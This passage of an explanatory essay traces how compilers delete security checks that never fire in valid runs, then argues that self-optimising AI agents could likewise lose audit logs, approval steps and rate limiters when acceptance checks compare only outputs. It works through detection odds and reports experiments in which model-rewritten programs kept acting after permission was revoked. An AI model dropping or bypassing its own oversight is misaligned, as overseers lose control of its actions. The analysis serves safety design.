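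They also wrote a small login program with three bugs modelled on real ones. Without optimisation, the sanitizers caught all three, the last once the other two had been fixed. They caught none at a moderate or a higher level of optimisation. At the higher level, the compiler also removed the password check, so the program let anyone in.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's checks survive better, because Clang adds them before it optimises and the optimiser has no access to the code of the functions they call. But a programmer can mark a function as "pure", which tells the compiler that the function only returns a result. A failed check inside that function would also stop the program with an error report, so the compiler treats failure as impossible and may delete the check.

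In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan and colleagues put 28 of their 280 cases in a category for lost run-time protections. In one of these cases, Clang never inserted a bounds check where a program read an array element through its address, so the category covers more than checks that an optimisation deleted. Its size is also only approximate, because the two reviewers chose the same category for only 252 of all 429 programs.

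### Guards that are idle in every accepted run

When a compiler deletes a password wipe, the password stays in memory even in valid runs. Deleting an overflow check, by contrast, changes the program's behaviour only in runs that the C standard leaves undefined. The programmer wrote the check for those runs, but the standard places no requirements on what the program does in them.

This generalises beyond C. A run is accepted if the optimiser must reproduce its result, and a guard is idle if it never fires in an accepted run. An optimiser can delete an idle guard to save time without changing any result it must reproduce. STACK's condition R(x) ∧ Δ(x) tests for idle guards, where the accepted runs are those without undefined behaviour.

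A C programmer can avoid the problem by testing before the undefined operation, as Pinski advised felix-gcc to do. For the allocation example, that means:

```c
if (nrelems > INT_MAX / 4)
    exit(1);
int size = nrelems * 4;
```

`INT_MAX` is the largest value of an `int`, so the limit is 536,870,911. Given 1,073,741,825, the program now exits before it multiplies. This run is valid, so the compiler has to keep the check.

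That remedy can fail if the optimiser accepts any rewrite that passes a set of tests, because it can then delete the corrected check too unless a test asks for more than 536,870,911 entries. It can also delete a limit, an alarm or an AI system's approval step that no test triggers. A C compiler has to show that a guard can't fire in any valid run before deleting it, but an optimiser that relies on tests only needs the guard not to fire in those tests. Most good guards rarely fire, so a small set of tests will often make them look useless.

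### Speed, options and warnings

Compiler developers reply that these assumptions make programs faster. Many useful optimisations depend on them, including the removal of null checks that really are redundant and the simplification of loop counters. In *RE: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, the LLVM researcher Nuno Lopes told Lucian Popescu, who was planning a study of the question, that he didn't think the gain was negligible. He pointed to a loop that ran 39% faster and suggested measuring the effect of each kind of undefined behaviour.

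*Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) reports that whole programs gained little on average from optimisations that exploit undefined behaviour. Where disabling these optimisations did slow a program down, small improvements to the optimiser or link-time optimisation could often recover the loss. Xu and colleagues had measured larger slowdowns with existing compiler options, perhaps because those options disable more than they need to. For sanitizers, Isemann and colleagues built a version of Clang without the 17 problematic optimisations. AddressSanitizer normally makes programs 91% slower, and with this version it made them 95% slower. These optimisations therefore speed up some loops a great deal, but probably not the average program.

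Developers also point out that programmers can switch the assumptions off. The option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` would have kept the check in the tun code, and the kernel's developers adopted it after the exploit. But a programmer has to know about an option to use it, and when Wang and colleagues wrote, GCC had no option for oversized shifts or division. Other compilers may not support GCC's options or may interpret them differently. Lowering the optimisation level isn't reliable either, because some compilers the team tested deleted checks even at the lowest level.

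Warnings would help programmers who don't know the rules. In 2009, Sabin, in *Re: Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day*, asked why GCC had no warning for the null checks it deleted. Such warnings are hard to design well because many of a compiler's deletions are harmless. A programmer may reuse code that includes a null check where the pointer can't be null, and a warning each time would soon become a nuisance. STACK avoids many of these false alarms by ignoring code that comes from macros and inlined functions, but it misses some bugs as a result. It also took 62 minutes to analyse the Linux kernel, on top of the 33 minutes needed to compile it.

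Isemann and colleagues found that neither GCC nor Clang reliably warned about any of the optimisations that suppress sanitizer reports. Part of the reason is that Clang's optimiser can inline functions and its warning system can't, so the optimiser deletes code using information the warning system lacks. Link-time optimisation makes the problem worse, because neither compiler issues warnings at that stage.

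## Why a lost security property is harder to detect than a wrong output

A tester can show that an optimiser has produced a wrong output by finding one input on which the old and new versions return different results. A leak is harder to demonstrate. When compilers broke constant-time code, every run still returned the right answer, and the fault appeared only when somebody compared runs that used different keys.

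### Properties of one run and properties of several

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, turned this difference into a pair of definitions. They describe a run as a trace, the sequence of states that a program passes through, and a program as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if all of its traces are acceptable:

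T ⊆ P

The rule that a log entry follows every payment is a trace property, because an auditor can judge each run from the record of that run alone. Clarkson and Schneider give another example of a trace property, a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file.

A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable programs, each of which is itself a set of traces. A program satisfies it if

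T ∈ H

The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference. Roughly, it requires that runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an observer, so a single run can't violate it. In the simple exponentiation program, an observer who sees a run take 7 microseconds learns nothing about the exponent unless another exponent would have taken a different time.

Hyperproperties can describe performance and monitoring as well as secrecy. A requirement that the average response time over all runs be under a second is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. If the limit applies to the average within each run, it is a trace property. A requirement that a program give the same answers with monitoring on or off is also a hyperproperty, because checking it means comparing a monitored run with an unmonitored one.

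Even a trace property can be awkward to test. If a log entry must come before each payment, a run violates the rule as soon as an unlogged payment leaves. If the entry may come afterwards, the program could still write it later, so a tester has to wait for the run to end or set a deadline.

For many forms of noninterference, it takes a pair of runs to show a violation, and some hyperproperties need more. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k across its runs. If each run outputs one share, fewer than k runs cannot reveal a violation.

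A checker can provably turn a property such as noninterference into an ordinary trace property of a larger program. It combines the original program with a copy whose variables are renamed, gives both the same public input but different secrets, and checks that their public results agree. The combined program has far more possible states to check. A program with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and two copies together have about a trillion.

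### The refinement paradox

Alive2 checks refinement, which lets an optimiser remove behaviours that the source program permits but not add new ones. The optimised program's set of traces, T′, is therefore a subset of the source's set, T. Refinement preserves trace properties because if every trace in T is acceptable, so is every trace in T′. For example, if a payment program may write each log entry to either of two files, an optimised version that always uses the first file still logs every payment.

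Hyperproperties have no such protection. Clarkson and Schneider's example resembles the one from Barthe. A program prints 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and its specification doesn't settle which. The table compares it with two refinements:

| Program | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 | Does the output reveal h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: prints 0, 1 or h | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | No |
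| Refinement that always prints 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Refinement that always prints h | 0 | 1 | Yes |

This is the refinement paradox. The source was secure because it had the same set of possible outputs for both values of h, and removing runs made the two sets differ.

If a compiler's rules allow an uninitialised variable to have any value, then a compiled program that prints whatever was in the register is a valid refinement, even if the register held part of a key.

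Refinement preserves some hyperproperties, though. One example is the rule that all runs with the same public input must look the same to the observer. If no two such runs in T look different, the same is true of any subset of T. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed. A programmer can therefore avoid the paradox by leaving the compiler no choice about anything the observer sees.

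*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco et al., 2019) explains that a correct compiler preserves every trace property and every subset-closed hyperproperty, including the usual form of noninterference, as long as the source and compiled programs' traces record the same kinds of events.

The deleted password wipes and the broken constant-time code fail that last condition. The source code fully determined its output, so the paradox doesn't explain these failures. The attacker saw leftover memory or running time, which the source program's traces don't include. Abate and colleagues model time by attaching a number to each compiled trace. Two runs with different secrets and the same public output satisfy noninterference if each takes 42 units of time, but not if one takes 42 and the other 43. A proof about the outputs covers both cases, so a correct compiler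 guarantees noninterference here only against an attacker who can't measure time.

### Leaky triples

Translation validation checks each optimised program for wrong outputs. A similar check could look for new leaks if leftover memory were included in what the observer sees. *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2016) establishes how hard this check would be for dead store elimination.

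Their programs take secret and public inputs. The attacker knows the program's code, sees its outputs, and can read its variables when it ends. A leaky triple (a, b, c) consists of two different secrets, a and b, and a public input c, for which the runs on (a, c) and (b, c) do one of two things:

- they produce different sequences of outputs, or
- they both end, and at least one variable has a different final value.

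Suppose an optimiser turns program P into program Q. The transformation is correct if P and Q produce the same sequence of outputs on every input. It is secure if every leaky triple of Q is also a leaky triple of P, so Q may leak only in cases where P already leaked.

For example, let P read a password into x, use it and set x to 0, and let Q be the same program without the last step:

| Program | Final x if the password is 1111 | Final x if the password is 2222 | Leaky triple? |
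|---|---|---|---|
| P, with the wipe | 0 | 0 | No |
| Q, without the wipe | 1111 | 2222 | Yes |

Showing that an output is wrong takes two runs, one of P and one of Q. Showing that Q has a new leak takes four, two of each, because the tester also has to show that P didn't leak in the same case.

A simpler definition would require only that a secure source program compiles to a secure one. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, explain why this definition is too weak. Suppose a program stops early if its key is invalid. The source isn't secure, because it already leaks whether the key is valid. The simpler definition would therefore let the compiler do anything to it, including delete the wipe. Leaky triples avoid this problem because two valid keys look the same to the attacker in the source program but different once the wipe is gone.

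Deng and Namjoshi acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much a program leaks. For example, it would miss a transformation that leaves a password in memory where the source program left only a hash of it. Different passwords practically always have different hashes, so the two programs have almost the same leaky triples, but the second leak is much worse. Deng and Namjoshi's own example is a source program that reveals the last four digits of a credit card number and a transformed version that reveals the whole number. They say this would count as secure, but their definition does catch it, because two cards with the same last four digits form a leaky triple only in the transformed version.

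### How hard the check is

Deng and Namjoshi gave their imaginary checker the two programs and a list of the deleted stores. They proved the following:

| Question about the deletion | Programs covered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | All | Polynomial time |
| Is it secure? | Finite-state programs without loops | co-NP-complete |
| Is it secure? | All finite-state programs | PSPACE-complete |
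| Is it secure? | All | Undecidable |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length, which usually makes a problem manageable. The checker verifies correctness by repeating the liveness analysis on P to confirm that each deleted store was dead, then confirming that P and Q are otherwise identical.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete problem. An insecure deletion is easy to prove once somebody has found a leaky triple, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. No algorithm can correctly answer every case of an undecidable problem.

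The proof for programs without loops uses a logical formula φ, such as "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₁". The variables in the formula are public inputs, y is a secret bit, and z is a variable that starts as false:

```
P:  z := (φ and y);  z := false
Q:  z := (φ and y)
```

Nothing reads z after the last store in P, so that store is dead and deleting it is correct. If some choice of public inputs makes φ true, Q ends with z equal to y on those inputs, which leaks the secret. The example formula is true when x₁ is false and x₂ is true, so here the deletion is insecure. If no choice makes φ true, z always ends as false and nothing leaks. The deletion is therefore secure exactly when φ can never be true, and deciding this is a standard co-NP-complete problem. With 100 variables, a checker that tried every combination would have to test about 10³⁰.

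### The proof from the halting problem

For programs with loops, Deng and Namjoshi used an even shorter construction. Let R be any program without inputs or outputs. Let h be a secret bit and l a variable that starts as false, neither of which appears in R:

```
P:  R;  l := h;  l := false
Q:  R;  l := h
```

The argument goes as follows:

1. Nothing reads l after P's last store, so the store is dead and deleting it is correct.
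2. If R halts, P ends with l false whatever the secret is, but Q ends with l equal to h. The secrets "true" and "false" then form a leaky triple of Q but not of P, so the deletion is insecure.
3. If R never halts, neither program reaches its end. Neither produces any output or final values, so Q has no leaky triples and the deletion is secure.

The deletion is therefore secure exactly when R never halts. A checker that could always decide whether such a deletion is secure could also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If R has only finitely many states, deciding whether it halts is possible but PSPACE-complete, so the security check is at least that hard.

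Suppose R checks the odd numbers in order and halts if it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. To decide whether deleting an assignment after R is secure, a checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries. The correctness check doesn't require an answer, because the assignment is dead whether or not R halts.

The comparison is a little unfair to security, however, because the theorems compare an approximate test for correctness with an exact test for security. The journal version of the paper, *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2018), specifies that the deleted stores are ones that a "standard, imprecise liveness analysis" has found to be dead. Such an analysis misses some useless stores. If it had to find them all, correctness would be undecidable too. For example, if a program sets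 x to 5, runs R and then prints x, where x would otherwise be 0, deleting the assignment is correct exactly when R never halts. A liveness analysis avoids this problem by treating the store as live.

### A removal algorithm that plays safe

Deng and Namjoshi also devised an approximate method for security. Their algorithm deletes only the dead stores it can show to be harmless, instead of checking a deletion afterwards.

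It relies on taint analysis, which marks a variable as tainted wherever its value may depend on a secret. Only secret inputs start out tainted. An assignment taints a variable if the new value depends on anything tainted, and otherwise removes any taint, as when a variable is set to 0. When an `if` tests a tainted value, every variable that either branch assigns becomes tainted, because its value afterwards may reveal which branch ran. For a loop, the analysis repeats until the marks stop changing.

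The algorithm then deletes a dead store to x in any of these cases:

- **Another assignment always follows.** Every path from the store to the end of the program passes through another assignment to x. In `x = 0; x = 5;`, the compiler may delete the first assignment because the second also destroys the secret.
- **x is clean before the store and at the end of the program.** The program may have set x to 0 before it read any password, for example.
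- **x is clean before the store, and the store is the last one.** Every complete run must pass through the store, and no later assignment to x may be reachable. Without the store, x simply keeps its earlier, harmless value.

The algorithm keeps the password wipe, which fits none of these cases because no other assignment follows it and x is tainted just before it. Deng and Namjoshi proved that the algorithm never adds a leaky triple. It runs in polynomial time because it doesn't try to solve the hard problem. In the construction with R, for example, it keeps `l := false` without determining whether R halts.

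As a result, the algorithm keeps some stores needlessly. Deng and Namjoshi give the example of a program that reads a password into x, uses it, reads a password into x again and then returns. The second assignment is dead, and deleting it would be harmless because x holds a password either way. But the algorithm keeps it because x is tainted just before the assignment.

Deng and Namjoshi's algorithm needs to know which inputs are secret, and if there are several functions, the taint analysis has to cover the whole program. The modified Clang by Yang and colleagues doesn't need this information and keeps stores that look like wipes. In return, Deng and Namjoshi's algorithm comes with a proof, but they didn't measure how much its unnecessary stores slow a program down.

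### When correctness implies security

Some optimisations don't need a special algorithm, because their correctness proofs also show that they are secure. Such a proof usually matches each state of the new program with a state of the original. Deng and Namjoshi define a stricter kind of matching, which they call strict refinement in the conference paper and secure refinement, with slightly looser conditions, in the journal version. The looser version adds three conditions:

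- A final state of the new program matches only final states of the original.
- If two initial states of the new program look the same to the attacker, so do the matching states of the original.
- If two final states of the new program look different to the attacker, so do the matching states of the original.

Under these conditions, any pair of runs that reveals a secret in the optimised program corresponds to a pair that revealed it in the original, so the optimisation adds no leaky triples.

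Constant propagation, which replaces a variable with its value where the compiler knows it, meets the conditions because every variable has the same value at matching points in both programs. Merging consecutive blocks of code, removing a branch that can never run, loop unrolling and loop peeling (moving one iteration of a loop outside it) meet them for the same reason. Dead store elimination fails the third condition because, without the wipe, the final states with x equal to 1111 and 2222 look different, but both match a state of the original in which x is 0.

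A more troubling failure is the conversion to static single assignment (SSA) form, in which each variable has only one assignment. Modern compilers rely heavily on this form, and LLVM's IR uses it. The conversion splits x into two variables:

```c
// Before
x = read_password();
use(x);
x = 0;

// After
x1 = read_password();
use(x1);
x2 = 0;
```

Nothing now clears `x1`. Whether the password survives in the compiled program depends on whether a later step, which assigns variables to registers and memory, puts `x2` in the same place as `x1`. This probably explains why the assignments at the end of OpenSSH's SHA-1 code disappeared before dead store elimination had run. *Securing The SSA Transform* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2017) describes a way to restore a program's original level of security after the conversion and the optimisations that follow it.

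"Secure" in these results refers only to outputs and the final values of variables. Deng and Namjoshi point out that the results don't cover timing attacks, so a loop optimisation they prove secure may still change how long a program takes for different keys.

### Log entries and the limits of the theorems

The hardness results concern the worst case, and the proofs use artificial programs. Real password functions seldom contain an unsolved mathematical problem before the code that wipes the password. The theorems rule out a checker that is always right, but a checker could still be useful most of the time. Deng and Namjoshi didn't measure how often a real deletion would be difficult to judge.

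A tester can also check a stricter property than security requires, such as that x is 0 when the function returns. This is a trace property, so a single run can violate it. A tester who can read the program's memory could therefore check it on any run, without comparing runs with different passwords. The stricter property would rule out some harmless programs, such as one that overwrites the password with 5.

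The theorems are also about information leaks, and a missing log entry is usually a different sort of fault. The programs in the journal version have an explicit output statement, `out(e)`, and a correct transformation must preserve the whole sequence of outputs. Compare two ways to record a payment:

```
out(amount)              // sends the entry out of the program
last_payment := amount   // stores the entry in a variable
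```

If the compiler drops the first line, the output is wrong, and an ordinary correctness check covers that. If nothing reads `last_payment`, the second line is a dead store and the compiler may delete it. How hard it is to detect the missing log entry therefore depends largely on whether the checker compares log entries. If it does, the rule that a log entry follows every payment is an ordinary trace property. Refinement preserves it, and a single run that makes a payment without logging it exposes the fault.

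That run may still be hard to find, because output equivalence is undecidable for arbitrary rewrites and a tester's sample of inputs may not include one that leads to a payment.

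## The argument that a self-optimising AI could lose its oversight

A C compiler may delete a password wipe because leftover memory isn't on the list of things it has to preserve. A self-optimising AI has a similar list, namely whatever its acceptance check compares, and the people who wrote the check may have left out the system's logs and approval steps. The argument that the system could then lose them has four premises:

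1. The system rewrites code that includes its own oversight code.
2. It accepts a rewrite if the checked outputs stay the same and the cost falls.
3. The oversight code costs something to run and doesn't affect the checked outputs.
4. The search for cheaper code will sooner or later produce a version without it.

If all four are true, the system ends up running without oversight, even though the acceptance check worked as designed and the AI didn't try to escape control.

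### Who has made the argument

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating this argument in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They write about agents, which pair a language model with a program that lets it use tools and take actions. Tools that validate inputs, verify permissions or undo mistakes take time and sometimes block an action that would have scored well. Unless the score also counts safety, selection favours versions of the agent without them. "The agent does not need to 'decide' to bypass its own safeguards", they write, because the optimisation loop finds the bypass anyway. They argue this from how selection works and didn't measure how often it happens.

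Lin and colleagues think in terms of biological evolution. Adam Chlipala, who works on verified compilers at MIT, drew the comparison with compilers in *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers*. He imagines a compiler that repeatedly compiles its own source code and gets faster each time. Suppose it provably preserves the input-output behaviour of every program it compiles. Since the compiler is itself a program, each compiled copy behaves like the one before it and so, by induction, like the original.

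The induction preserves only the properties that the proof covers, and Chlipala warns that the proof may not cover running time. His examples concern leaked secrets. In one, an email server's response time depends on what is in somebody else's inbox. Extending these examples to logs and approval steps is an inference, and the argument below is based mostly on reasoning rather than reported results.

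Repeated rewriting makes a loss harder to reverse. If the system compares each rewrite only with the version just before it, a log that disappears in the seventh rewrite is already missing from the baseline for the eighth. Even a check on every byte of output would find no difference. Lin and colleagues describe a slower version, in which each generation weakens a safety mechanism by less than the check allows. If a check allows a loss of 1% of log entries per rewrite, 100 rewrites could leave only 37% of them. An auditor would have to compare the latest version with the original to see the total loss. Optimisation would not favour restoring the entries either, because that would use more resources.

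### Faulty checks and sabotage

A system can also lose its oversight because the check is faulty or because somebody sabotages it, but those failures call for different remedies.

A faulty verifier accepts rewrites it was meant to reject, and fixing the verifier solves that problem. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that edits its own program, reports that two of the verifiers its operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. In the four-premise argument, however, the verifier works as designed, so someone has to notice that it should check more before it can be improved.

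Ken Thompson described the classic case of sabotage in a self-compiling program in a 1984 lecture, which Chlipala retells. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a back door to one particular program and adds the alteration itself to any compiler it compiles. The attacker then restores the clean source code, and the back door survives only in the machine code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents that write their own next versions. There the attacker can't edit the agent, but supplies poisoned tasks for the benchmark the agent uses to evaluate itself.

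When an optimisation removes a log, there is no attacker, so a search for hidden triggers or suspicious contributors would find nothing. But anyone who compares the old source code with the new can see the deletion, so it is much easier to find than Thompson's back door.

### A toy agent

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. At each step it handles one invoice and returns "paid" or "refused". It has three pieces of oversight code:

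- An audit log adds a line to a file for every payment.
- An approval step sends any payment above $50,000 to a manager and waits for a reply. One invoice in 10,000 is that large.
- A rate limiter lets through at most 60 payments a minute and holds the rest until the next minute.

Suppose an optimiser produces three rewrites, each missing one of these parts, and a tester can use any of three checks. The simplest compares return values. The second compares every message and file that goes in or out, in order, but ignores their timing. The third is a load test that sends 200 invoices a minute, compares return values and counts the payments that leave each minute.

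| Part removed | Return values | All input and output | Under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Not detected | Detected at the first payment | Not detected |
| Approval step | Detected only if the manager refuses a large test invoice | Detected if the tests include a large invoice | Detected only if the manager refuses a large test invoice |
| Rate limiter | Not detected | Not detected, because the same payments leave in the same order | Detected |

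No single check catches everything. The removal of the approval step is especially hard to detect, because a test can reveal it only by triggering that step. Even then, a check on return values will miss the removal if the tester has replaced the manager with a stand-in that always says yes, because the agent returns "paid" whether or not it requests approval.

Suppose the tester compares all input and output on 1,000 invoices drawn independently at random. Each has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being too small to need approval, so the chance that none of them needs it is:

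(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The check therefore misses the removal about 90% of the time. To cut that to 5%, the tester needs n invoices, where:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 test steps for one guard. If the manager refuses one request in 20, a check on return values needs about 600,000 steps, because a refusal comes up only once in 200,000.

These figures are also too optimistic if the search can make repeated attempts. If 20 rewrites drop the approval step and each is tested on a fresh sample of 30,000 invoices, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing one fixed sample avoids this, but if that sample contains no large invoice, all 20 rewrites pass.

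A tester who knows about the approval step can check it far better with a single test, an invoice for $60,000, than with random sampling. Random sampling matters for the guards that nobody remembered to list. After a program has rewritten itself many times, an old list of guards may no longer match the code.

### A compiler would have to keep the log

The toy agent writes its log to a file, so under the as-if rule a C compiler would have to keep those writes. This is probably the best objection to the argument, because it comes from the comparison with compilers on which the argument relies. Correct optimisation can remove the rate limiter's delays or a record kept only in memory, but not an ordinary log. An AI could lose an ordinary log only if its acceptance check covers less of the program's behaviour than a compiler's does.

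An AI can optimise code under a check as strict as a conventional compiler's or stricter, at least where people have already specified what counts as correct. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, to the language Lean. An AI agent then tried to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping its correctness guarantees. The model Astra worked for 24 active hours without further human input and produced 106 variants that completed the full build of the compiler and its proofs in Lean, and 40 in Rocq, the original proof language.

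Such a check would still miss what a compiler misses. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent wrote two versions of each of three optimisations. One version relies on translation validation, and the agent proved the other correct in advance. One of the three optimisations was dead assignment elimination, the kind that deletes password wipes. Neither method would normally prevent it from deleting a wipe, because the deletion doesn't change the program's output.

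Agents usually face much looser tests than this. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, current leaderboards rank agents by task success and either treat cost, delay, safety and the quality of the agent's trace (the record of what it did) as secondary or leave them out. An agent that stopped keeping a log would therefore not lose its rank.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) goes further towards safety but still scores only the final files and the final state of the workspace. It divides each task into modules and computes:

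Q = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here x is 1 for a module that passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, w is the module's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The factor g is 1 if the agent passes every safety gate and 0 otherwise. The gates cover tampering with protected resources, disclosing sensitive data and taking prohibited actions. If an optimiser used this score as its acceptance check, a version of the toy agent that made unapproved payments could score zero, provided a test triggered such a payment. A version that only stopped logging would probably keep its full score unless the log was one of the required files.

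*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding more safety tests before each new version takes over writing the next one. However, *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) points out that if test results are combined into a weighted score, a gain in speed or accuracy can offset an authorisation failure. For example, if authorisation tests made up a tenth of the score and a rewrite failed 1% of them, it would lose only 0.1% of the total, which a slight gain in speed could offset.

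The second premise also describes a stricter check than most self-improving systems use. These systems are meant to get better at a task, so they can't require the same outputs as before and instead accept a version that scores well. A rewrite therefore has more room to drop a safety property than it would under an output-equivalence check.

### Oversight outside the rewritten code

Developers can make the first premise false by keeping the oversight where the optimiser can't edit it. *Infinity Machine* has a protected kernel that grades each new version in a separate sandbox and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file. In *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, the optimiser may revise an agent's role instructions and the flow of information, but not its tools, credentials, policies or approvals, or the mechanism that decides which version is deployed. C programmers get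 similar protection when they call a wiping function in a library that the compiler's optimiser never processes.

Other systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold, the program around the model, as the part that builds the model's context, selects its actions and enforces constraints. The scaffold is also one of the two main things self-improving agents change, and some methods redesign all of it. Lin and colleagues argue that a guardrail built into such a scaffold becomes one more thing to optimise. They concede that the problem is weaker where the designers keep control of the outer loop that proposes and selects new versions.

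However, keeping the overseer outside the AI doesn't protect the calls to it. Suppose the toy agent's approval service runs on a separate machine that the AI can't modify. The line of code that sends requests to the service is still in the agent. If a rewrite deletes that line, the service still works but no longer receives any requests.

Something close to this happened in experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They started with correct programs that checked permission before every protected action, and had language models rewrite them to make them more efficient. One shortcut was to store the result of the last check and check again only when an access token's version number changed. This passed all the tests, because at that stage withdrawing permission always changed that number. The researchers then added a rule that made permission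 depend on a second grant, further up the chain, which could be revoked without changing the token's version number. When that happened, the optimised agent kept acting after its permission had ended, because it no longer checked the information that would have shown this, although that information was still available.

External oversight works better when the action can't happen without it. If the bank refuses any payment above $50,000 that lacks the manager's signature, a rewrite that skips the approval step makes large payments fail, which changes the output. A log of events inside the agent, such as its reasons for choosing one supplier over another, is harder to enforce this way, because no outside service has access to those events.

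### What removal would save

The optimiser selects a version without oversight only if it measures a saving, and the saving is often tiny. Suppose each step of the toy agent takes two seconds, mostly spent waiting for the language model, and a log write takes a tenth of a millisecond. Removing the log would save 0.005% of the time, which is smaller than the ordinary variation between test runs.

The approval step takes more time. If the manager takes ten minutes to reply, one request in 10,000 steps adds an average of 0.06 seconds per step, or 3%. But a test run without a large invoice never includes that wait, so deleting the step appears to save almost nothing. Generally, a test that doesn't reveal the loss of an idle guard also shows little gain from removing it. This is a serious objection to the argument, and it suggests that an optimiser trying to save time is less likely to remove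 rarely used guards than the 90% figure implies.

It doesn't cover every case. Some guards, such as a permission lookup before every action, take longer to check than to act on, and those slow down every test. An optimiser might also measure efficiency in live operation but compare outputs only on test cases. It would then detect the time saved by removing ten-minute waits for approval, but not the missing approvals. Speed also isn't the only possible goal. Zhang and colleagues asked some of their models for clearer code instead of more efficient code, and someone tidying a program may well remove a branch that never seems to run.

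A developer doesn't have to choose between efficiency and oversight. Oversight can itself save money, for example when a permission check stops an agent from starting a job that is bound to fail, and an optimiser can find large savings without giving up safety. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the full set of tests on every new version from the start. The final programs were fully correct and cut the cost of the services they used by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of testing. An optimiser that considers only cost would still take any further saving it could get from weaker checks.

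### Whether the search would find it

A compiler pass works through a whole function systematically, but a language model proposes one rewrite at a time and may never propose a particular deletion. In the experiment with the new permission rule, Zhang and colleagues had three models each produce 24 optimised programs. Once the rule changed, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail by not completing permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the original programs stayed correct.

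This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, but it is an imperfect example. The models had the full safety rules, and the tests covered authorisation as well as results. The optimised programs had passed those tests under the rules in force when the models wrote the programs. The tasks were also small and controlled. Still, the experiment shows that a search for savings can weaken a permission check in a way that passes every test and fails later.

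Some optimisers add safeguards instead of removing them. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studied automated systems that read an agent's failures and propose changes to its scaffold. Because these systems keep changes that reduce observed failures, without checking whether the changes were needed, they can add guardrails against failures that never happened. In single proposals, this happened only under particular conditions, including instructions worded as if failures had occurred. A search rewarded for fewer failures may therefore accumulate guardrails, while one rewarded for lower cost has an incentive to remove them. The argument's premise is plausible only for a system rewarded for lower cost.

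The other big difference from a compiler is that a language model can infer what code is for from the function's name, the comment above it and the company's audit policy, and then leave the code in place. This probably prevents many removals.

Even a rare mistake becomes likely over a long series of rewrites. If a model carelessly drops the oversight log in 1% of its rewrites, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 is about 99%. The check compares only outputs and resource use, so a version without the log stays if its outputs are no worse and it seems to use fewer resources. An earlier rewrite might also have removed the comment that explained why the log was there.

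A second model could review each change, but its judgement may also be unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which four fixed checks can overrule the model that audits changes to a prompt. Two limit how many examples and edits each round can add. The third scans new text for instructions to read files, browse or run commands, and the fourth confirms that the prompt still has a valid form and specifies the same kind of output. A small edit that deleted the words "ask a manager first" could apparently pass all four, and the auditing model would then have to catch it.

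### The Gödel machine

Many of these objections depend on the weakness of tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that uses proofs instead. It may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment and a second program, the proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and the cost of every instruction. A utility function u defines its goal, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that:

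u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

When a Gödel machine finds a proof that switching to a rewrite of its own code is worth more than continuing to search, it makes the switch. Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, such a switch is globally optimal in the sense that waiting for a better rewrite would be worth less. The value of continuing to search already accounts for everything the machine might find later.

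Suppose the machine keeps a log that its utility function doesn't include. It has 10,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Each step's log entry subtracts 0.001 units, and carrying out a rewrite that removes the log subtracts 2. Its utility is 10,000 − 10 = 9,990 if it keeps the log and 10,000 − 2 = 9,998 if it removes it. If no better rewrite is in prospect, the machine can prove that it should remove the log. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so that the machine may make any change that it can prove doesn't lower its utility, which could include removing a log that has no effect on utility.

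Schmidhuber says the machine may delete most of its slower software, including seemingly essential parts such as the proof searcher, if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. He repeated the point in *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, writing that each rewrite can be optimal for the utility function, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. This condition doesn't protect a log to which the old function assigned no value.

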